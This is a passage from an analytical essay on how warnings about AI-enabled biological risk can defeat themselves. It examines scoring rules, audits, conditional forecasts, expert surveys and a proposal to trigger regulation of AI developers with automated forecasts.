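Many forecasters have very little to gain by distorting a forecast. In a simple model of a prediction market, Oesterheld and colleagues find that the maximum size of a trader's error is smaller when the trader holds a smaller share of the market. An ordinary Metaculus user has almost nothing to gain, while a prominent biologist or a developer might have a lot. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes removing the incentive by making forecasters compete in a zero-sum game.

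### Paying forecasters a salary and auditing them

Auditing forecasters is another way to discourage manipulation. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, treats the honest report as the probability before anyone reacts, which is 0.6 in the example. The further a forecaster's report is from this probability, the more likely an audit is to detect the misreport and lead to a penalty.

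Chan looked at two kinds of influence. The probability may drift towards the forecast, as when people who expect inflation buy early and push prices up. Or an extreme forecast may pull the probability back towards one half, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems certain. In both cases, no strictly proper rule makes the honest report the best one, however large the penalty, unless the probability is exactly 0, one half or 1. Otherwise, the forecaster can do better with a tiny lie, which improves the expected score while adding almost nothing to the expected penalty.

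A heeded warning can push a risk from above one half to far below it, so it fits neither case well. But the result also holds in the trigger example. Adding a penalty to the Brier score whose expected value is the squared distance between the report and 0.6 raises the best report from 0.3 to 0.35. A penalty ten times as large raises it to about 0.55, still below the honest 0.6.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary regardless of accuracy. Only the audit then depends on the report, and the best report is 0.6. This works in theory, but it leaves little need for the forecaster because, as Chan acknowledges, it assumes that the auditor in effect knows the true probability.

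A more realistic audit would look for evidence of what the forecaster believed, such as an email in which they put the risk at 0.6 when their published forecast was 0.3. That could catch manipulation, but an expert who sincerely overrated the model would pass. Chan also sees no clear way to penalize a forecasting algorithm.

### Accuracy or usefulness

Accuracy may be the wrong standard for judging a warning. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of forecasts that affect their own outcomes, notes that doctors sometimes predict an illness to prevent it. If the patient takes the medication and stays well, people don't fault the doctor for the prediction.

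Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three standards for judging weather forecasts. Consistency is how well a forecast matches what the forecaster believes, quality is how well it matches what happens, and value is how much it helps people make decisions. Ana's warning was consistent with Ana's view of the unprotected model, poor in quality and very valuable. Murphy also reported that higher quality does not always bring higher value, at least when quality is measured too crudely. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, argue for measuring how much a forecast improves decisions.

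Suppose the harm would cost society 100 units and the safeguards cost 20. A trigger of 0.3 then makes sense because, at that risk, the expected cost is 30 with or without safeguards (with them, it is 20 plus 10 for the remaining risk). For Ana's model, safeguards cut the expected cost from 60 to 30, so the warning was worth 30. Ben's forecast changed nothing, so it had no value. If Ana had set off the same safeguards on a model with a risk of 0.1 either way, the warning would have wasted 20.

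This seems a fairer verdict on Ana and Ben, but value has serious faults as a score. Ana would have scored the same 30 by publishing 0.99, since any forecast of 0.3 or more has the same effect. Someone who warned about every model without examining any would gain value overall as long as more than four in ten were dangerous.

The larger difficulty is working out the 30. It depends on what the risk would have been without safeguards, and on whether the company would have added them anyway. Weather forecasters seldom face this problem. Evacuating a city doesn't change the hurricane's path, so they can check both the forecast and the decision against the same storm. Medical researchers can compare treated patients with untreated ones, but there is often no such comparison for an AI model.

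Scoring accuracy still has the advantage of needing only the forecast and the outcome, so a forecaster can't improve a Brier score by arguing about what might have happened. If accuracy isn't scored, a forecaster can raise false alarms without penalty, though companies may soon stop listening. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) models the share of people who act on a warning as depending on how often warnings prove false. The forecaster can then do more good by warning only at a higher probability than the costs alone would justify.

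But the preparedness paradox can also reduce trust in a good forecaster. A company that adds safeguards after each of five correct warnings, and then sees no harm, might reasonably start to doubt the forecaster. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, predicts that the platform would quickly lose trust if people's responses kept falsifying its forecasts. A bad Brier score for each heeded warning would speed up that loss of trust.

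Roulston and Smith recommend publishing probabilities instead of plain warnings, because this leaves the decision to the user. That is good advice for weather forecasters, but it doesn't fully work when a company adds safeguards whenever the forecast is 0.3 or higher, because the forecaster who chooses between 0.29 and 0.3 also decides whether the company adds them.

It is probably best to score forecasters on questions whose answers they can't affect, and to use that record to decide how far to trust their warnings. The forecasts of the 2025 laboratory trial met this condition, because the novices had already done most of the work. A virologist who forecast that trial well would deserve more attention when warning about the next model. The warning itself would go unscored unless somebody tested the model without its safeguards.

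Such records will be short for some time, because there have been very few laboratory trials to forecast. *Economic Forecasts and their Assessment*, a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, warns against judging forecasters on a few observations. Skill at predicting what novices do in a lab may also be weak evidence of skill at judging a new model.

One heeded warning hardly affects the average score of a forecaster with a long and varied record. The 0.25 difference between Ana's and Ben's scores adds only 0.005 to an average over 50 questions. An expert who publishes only warnings about dangerous models has no other forecasts to dilute the effect, and will look worse the more often companies listen.

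## Conditional forecasts as a remedy, and their limits

An expert who publishes a single number for the risk has to guess how the company will react to that number. The expert can avoid the guess by publishing two numbers, the risk if the company adds safeguards and the risk if it doesn't. For the model in the earlier examples, these are 0.1 and 0.6. The company's reaction determines which number applies but doesn't change either one.

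A conditional forecast is a set of forecasts like this, one for each possible response. It can be correct even when the company has a sharp threshold at 0.3, in which case no single number can be correct. With the earlier costs of 100 units for the harm and 20 for the safeguards, the two numbers also show the company that safeguards are worth adding. A single forecast of 0.3, which had the best expected score under that threshold, doesn't show how much the safeguards would help.

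Climate scientists already make conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projects temperatures separately for several emissions scenarios. If governments cut emissions, the high-emissions projection isn't wrong, because it applied only if they didn't.

### What has to be true for this to work

Boeken and colleagues describe the situation with a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another:

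$$\text{forecast} \rightarrow \text{response} \rightarrow \text{outcome}$$

If the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and no hidden factor affects both the response and the outcome, then the probability of the outcome given each response is the same whatever forecast is published. There is therefore exactly one correct conditional forecast. The paper also proves a converse. If the causal diagram allows the forecast to influence the outcome in any other way, some situation that fits the diagram has no correct conditional forecast.

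Their Covid-19 example shows how conditional forecasts can avoid this problem. If officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, any forecast that gives just one probability turns out wrong. Suppose instead that the forecaster publishes a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it, and officials choose the response with the lower number. They impose distancing, few cases follow, and the forecast for distancing is correct.

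### How AI warnings can break the condition

A warning about a model may reach attackers as well as the company. Suppose the risk without safeguards is 0.6, but publishing a forecast of p for that risk attracts enough attackers to raise it to 0.6 + 0.1p. An expert who publishes 0.6 makes the true figure 0.66, and the forecast that would remain accurate after publication is about 0.67. The error is small here, but it would be larger if attackers learned something new from the warning. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, concerns about such information hazards limited what an earlier forecasting tournament covered.

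Rival developers can react too. If the forecast covers harm from any company's model, a warning about one model may lead a competitor to add filters to its own. The expert can allow for this by giving a separate forecast for each combination of reactions, but if the company, its rival and the attackers can each react in two ways, that already takes eight forecasts.

The word "safeguards" can also cover several different responses. A company might add a weak filter after a forecast of 0.4 and a strong one after a forecast of 0.6, so the risk "with safeguards" would depend on what the expert published. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a professor who asks for predictions about several restaurants without saying what they would order, so the predictor can still influence the choice of dish. The more exactly a forecast describes each response, the less the predictor can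 influence the outcome in this way.

Hidden information is probably the most common problem, because companies run private tests. Suppose half of all new models carry a risk of 0.6 without safeguards and 0.1 with them, while the other half carry a risk of 0.02 either way. The company learns from its tests which models are dangerous and adds safeguards only to those. An outsider who doesn't know the test results can correctly forecast a risk of 0.1 if the company adds safeguards and 0.02 if it doesn't. Protecting every model rather than none would reduce the average risk from 0.31 to 0.06, but someone who read the two forecasts as the effect of safeguards would conclude that safeguards make models five times as dangerous.

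The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that prices in conditional prediction markets, where bets are cancelled if the stated condition doesn't occur, don't necessarily reflect the condition's effect. Even traders who don't think firing Elon Musk would itself hurt Tesla may expect its share price to be lower if the board fires him, because they think the board would do so only if its chair had turned against Musk and was ready to damage the company in other ways. Basing the decision on the market price doesn't help much. Someone who gives a coin a 40% chance of heads should pay more than 40 cents for a $1 bet on heads that goes ahead only if the final price is above 50 cents, because a price that high suggests other traders have evidence that heads is more likely.

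The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed making decisions with such markets, replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on Overcoming Bias, that prices conditional on a random decision solve the problem. A random decision, such as a coin toss, has no hidden reasons behind it. An expert can use the same idea without a market by forecasting what would happen if a coin toss decided whether the company added safeguards.

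### The 2025 survey on AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey is the main application of conditional forecasts to AI and biological weapons. Of its 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI would be able to do by early 2026. Williams and colleagues report that the experts' median rose from 0.3% to 1.5% under several of these assumptions, including that AI would match top virologists on a written test. The generalists' answers were similar.

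For safeguards, the participants assumed that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the 50% case, protections on AI models and screening of DNA orders lowered the median expert's estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, and so removed about

$$\frac{1.25 - 0.4}{1.25 - 0.3} \approx 0.89$$

of the risk that AI had added. This is only a rough figure, because it subtracts medians and a different expert may be in the middle for each question.

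Companies and governments can act on these two estimates without making either one wrong. If they adopt all the measures, the 1.25% estimate does not become a false alarm, because it was for a world without those measures. But if one company only adds a classifier, the world falls between the two scenarios, and neither estimate applies.

The jump from 0.3% to 1.5% is harder to interpret. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, so to imagine it happening by early 2026, they had to assume much faster AI progress, probably in other fields as well. Some of the extra risk may come from that wider progress rather than from skill at virology.

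AI had matched the virologists by April 2025, so the experts who stood by their conditional forecast should then have forecast 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters later that year about a similar event, the median was still 0.3%. The panels were different, so this doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent, but 1.5% doesn't seem to have become the standard estimate after the condition was met.

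Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts that depended on the result of a future laboratory trial. If 25% of novices with AI and 5% of those without it completed the core tasks, the median forecast risk of a major outbreak was 0.7%. If half of the novices completed them, it was 1.3%. These conditions are useful because everybody can see which one applies once someone has run the trial.

### The forecast that nobody checks

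A company either adds safeguards or doesn't, so only one of the expert's two forecasts can be compared with what happens. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that an ordinary proper scoring rule therefore does not make honest reporting the expert's best strategy when the forecasts are conditional.

Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. In AI terms, suppose a company will install either a classifier or a simpler keyword filter, whichever has the better forecast chance of surviving a month of attacks by hired testers. The true chances are 50% for the classifier and 25% for the keyword filter. The authors put a minus sign in front of the Brier score, so higher is better. An honest forecaster gets the classifier installed and has an expected score of

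$$-\left(0.5 \times 0.5^2 + 0.5 \times 0.5^2\right) = -0.25.$$

If the forecaster instead gives the classifier only a 20% chance and is honest about the keyword filter, the company installs the keyword filter. The expected score is then

$$-\left(0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2\right) \approx -0.19.$$

The forecaster does better because a poor filter's failure is easier to predict. The company ends up with the worse protection and never tests the classifier, so nobody discovers the lie.

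This kind of lie can hurt a forecaster's score less than exaggerating a single forecast. For example, the model with a risk of 0.2 without safeguards and 0.1 with them isn't worth protecting at a cost of 20. A forecaster who published one number had to exaggerate it to 0.3 to get safeguards, and was then scored on that number. With a conditional forecast, the forecaster can claim a risk of 0.6 without safeguards and honestly report 0.1 with them. The company adds the safeguards, only the honest number is scored, and the expected Brier score (lower is better) improves from 0.16 under full honesty to 0.09.

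The opposite lie, understating how much safeguards would help, is more dangerous. If a model has a 0.95 risk of causing harm without safeguards and a 0.5 risk with them, the company ought to add them. But harm is easier to predict when it's nearly certain, so a forecaster who cares only about the score would prefer that the company did nothing. Claiming that safeguards would reduce the risk only to 0.9 is enough to persuade the company not to add them.

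In all three cases the forecaster is honest about the response the company actually makes. Boeken and colleagues prove that even this honesty can't be guaranteed under the Brier score, or under any other ordinary scoring rule that can score a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event above a correct forecast of a hard one. For each of these rules, the company could react in some way that makes a wrong forecast score best.

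For example, the company might install a filter only if the expert forecasts a risk of 5% or less with it. The true risks are still 0.1 with the filter and 0.6 without. An honest expert reports 0.1, the company does nothing, and the expected Brier score is 0.24. An expert who reports 0.05 gets the filter installed and has an expected score of

$$(0.05 - 0.1)^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.0925,$$

even though the forecast for the response that followed was wrong. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't mean that every company creates this incentive. But a demand that safeguards nearly eliminate the risk is hardly far-fetched.

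### Repairs to the scoring

One repair is to reward forecasters according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, which Boeken and colleagues call a utility score. In the running example, the forecaster would lose 20 units if the company added safeguards, 100 if the harm happened, and 120 if both occurred. The expected loss is 30 with safeguards and 60 without them, so the forecaster wants the company to add them. Unlike a score for how much a warning helped, the utility score can be calculated from the decision and the outcome, without estimating what would have happened otherwise.

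A utility score doesn't require accurate numbers, though. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 lead to the same decision as 0.6 and 0.1, so they earn the same score. To fix this, Boeken and colleagues add a bonus for accuracy that is worth less than the difference between the two choices, which is 30 units here. With the bonus, the forecaster does best by being honest about the response the company chooses, but the forecast for the other response is still not checked. Somebody also has to decide how many units to assign to a pandemic and to a delay in vaccine research, and *Joint Scoring Rules* notes that such values are difficult to write down.

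If the same forecast covers many outcomes, scoring can remove the reward for predictability directly. Repeated outcomes make it possible to estimate the part of the expected Brier score that depends on how unpredictable the event is, and to subtract it. If an expert forecasts that a share p of novices will complete a task, and a share q̂ of n novices do, Boeken and colleagues' score for that forecast is

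$$(\hat q - p)^2 - \frac{\hat q(1 - \hat q)}{n - 1}.$$

With a forecast of 30% and 10 successes among 50 novices, this score is about 0.007. On average it equals the squared error alone, so the expert gains nothing by steering the company towards a predictable result. When the company responded gradually to a single forecast, the best report was 0.425 under the Brier score, but it would be the correct 0.4 under this score.

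The method needs at least two outcomes for each response that occurs, and more to keep the score from being very noisy. Trials with novices and repeated jailbreak attempts can provide these outcomes. The method can't score a forecast of one epidemic in one year, because there is only one outcome.

Randomising the response lets the company check both forecasts. It might choose its preferred option 95% of the time and the other 5%, and divide each score by the probability of the option it took. Scores for the rare option then count 20 times, which exactly offsets its rarity. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, the forecaster does best by reporting both numbers honestly. But the company would have to release a dangerous model without protection one time in 20, which no responsible company would do. A much smaller probability would be safer but would require far more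 data.

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the company towards a predictable outcome raises everyone's accuracy equally, so it doesn't improve any forecaster's score.

In the two-filter example, suppose Ana gives the classifier a 20% chance and Ben gives it the true 50%. The company believes the more favourable forecast for each filter and installs the classifier. Ana's expected Brier score is 0.34 and Ben's is 0.25, so lying puts Ana 0.09 behind Ben. If both had lied, either could have gained by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all forecasters, options and outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can ensure that the company learns its best option and takes it.

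Believing the more favourable forecast is harmless in theory because Hudson assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. In practice, it would mean trusting whichever expert thought the unprotected model was safest. With exactly two forecasters, the company can average their forecasts instead, but developers often know about tests that outside experts haven't seen. Hudson's experiments, which used small prediction models in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes, suggest the method may still work when forecasters disagree somewhat. Competition prevented the manipulation that otherwise developed, even when the models made different predictions. Forecasts for options the company rejects still go largely unchecked, unless it also randomises among options it would be willing to take.

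These repairs also assume that forecasters care only about their scores. A developer's employees may want to release the model they are forecasting, and a safety consultant may want the company to buy more safeguards. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies experts with their own stake in the decision. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a large enough reward for accuracy can outweigh a fixed outside interest, but not a forecaster's strong influence over whoever judges the outcome, because the profit from that influence grows with the reward. Any panel that resolves a forecasting question should therefore do so without seeing the forecasts.

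### Testing the version that nobody releases

If a board fires its chief executive, a forecast of how the company would have done under that executive can't be scored. An AI company can often observe both outcomes, by releasing a model with classifiers and refusal training and giving testers a version without them. Forecasts of what novices achieve with each version can then both be scored.

Testing the model without its safeguards removes much of the incentive to lie. Forecasters could exaggerate the risk from an unprotected model when nobody would ever check the number, but they can be found out if testers are going to measure what that model can do. The company should commit to the tests in advance, because if it tests the unprotected version only after an alarming forecast, a falsely reassuring one will never be checked. A trial that randomly assigns novices to the protected or unprotected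 version has most of the benefits of a randomised response, and no member of the public has to use an unprotected model.

Data filtering is more difficult, because somebody has to train a second model on the unfiltered text to get a version without the safeguard. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that its lists of dangerous biological topics went directly into the design of several leading models. An outsider who forecast what one of those models could do without filtering was probably forecasting the abilities of a model that doesn't exist. Comparing small matched models, trained with and without filtering, gives only a rough estimate of those abilities.

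Forecasts of harm can't be tested this way, because 2028 will happen only once, with whatever safeguards companies and governments have adopted by then. Even the forecast whose condition is met will get a nearly meaningless score. If there is no epidemic, a forecast of 1.25% gets a Brier score of 0.00016 and a forecast of 0.4% gets 0.00002.

Economists have proposed markets that resolve without an outside outcome, for questions whose answers nobody can verify. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that these markets reward honesty only if the participants start from a common set of beliefs. Forecasters of biological risk are far from sharing such beliefs. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the estimates of the probability of a major outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

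So it makes sense to divide a forecast of harm into two parts. Experts can first forecast what novices will achieve with the unprotected model, which a trial can check, and then estimate the risk of harm for each possible trial result. The link between lab success and an epidemic is still a matter of judgement, but the trial can show whether the experts misjudged the model's abilities.

### Regulating by conditional forecast

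*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes making conditional forecasts a legal trigger for intervention. A government agency or an outside body would run several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the developer's current and planned work continued. If the probability exceeded a set level, regulators would intervene, most naturally by pausing the work. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low enough for a fixed period.

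The argument for this design over ordinary if-then commitments is that a dangerous capability may appear before anyone has measured it. It also handles self-defeat fairly well. Abaluck's example is a forecast of the chance that OpenAI's GPT-7 contributes substantially to a biological incident with at least a million deaths by June 2029, if OpenAI releases it by June 2028 "without implementing enhanced biosecurity safeguards". If OpenAI reads the forecast and adds the safeguards, the forecast doesn't apply.

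"Current and planned work" is a worse condition than the one in that example, because the developer can change its plans after seeing the forecast. If it decides to add a filter, the filter becomes part of the planned work and the estimated risk falls. Abaluck would welcome this, since the rule is meant to make developers more careful. But nobody can tell from a falling forecast whether the danger was overrated or the plans improved, so each forecast should list the safeguards it assumes.

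If a forecast triggers a pause, the condition it was based on no longer holds, so nobody can score it. People would never learn from the predicted outcomes that a system raises false alarms, and they might learn that it missed a real danger only after a disaster. Abaluck therefore wants to test the systems on more frequent events, such as model release dates, benchmark results and minor security incidents. This is the right approach, although a pause could make a forecast of a release date false, and a system that predicts benchmark results well may not predict epidemics well.

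General forecasting ability is becoming less of an obstacle. Abaluck found that the best AI models, whose Brier scores had kept improving, were about as accurate as the median member of the public but still less accurate than superforecasters. Inside information could further improve their forecasts, if developers don't hide any. Abaluck proposes penalties for concealment, up to criminal liability, and would keep developers from knowing which AI systems were judging them.

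The most serious weakness is that the trigger uses only the forecast of risk if no new safeguards are added. A risk of 0.6 justifies a filter if the filter would lower it to 0.1, but not if it would lower it only to 0.55. Abaluck accepts that regulators would ideally know how each possible rule would change the risk, but thinks such forecasts would depend heavily on the details. They would, but a regulator choosing between a filter and a pause needs at least a rough estimate of the risk under each.

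For biology, a high forecast would be a better reason to require tests than to impose an immediate pause. Outsiders could test the model on harmless tasks with its safeguards off, and the results would show both whether the forecast of its abilities was right and whether the developer needed to do more. For AI that speeds up its own development, tests might come too late, so the case for pausing on a forecast alone is stronger.
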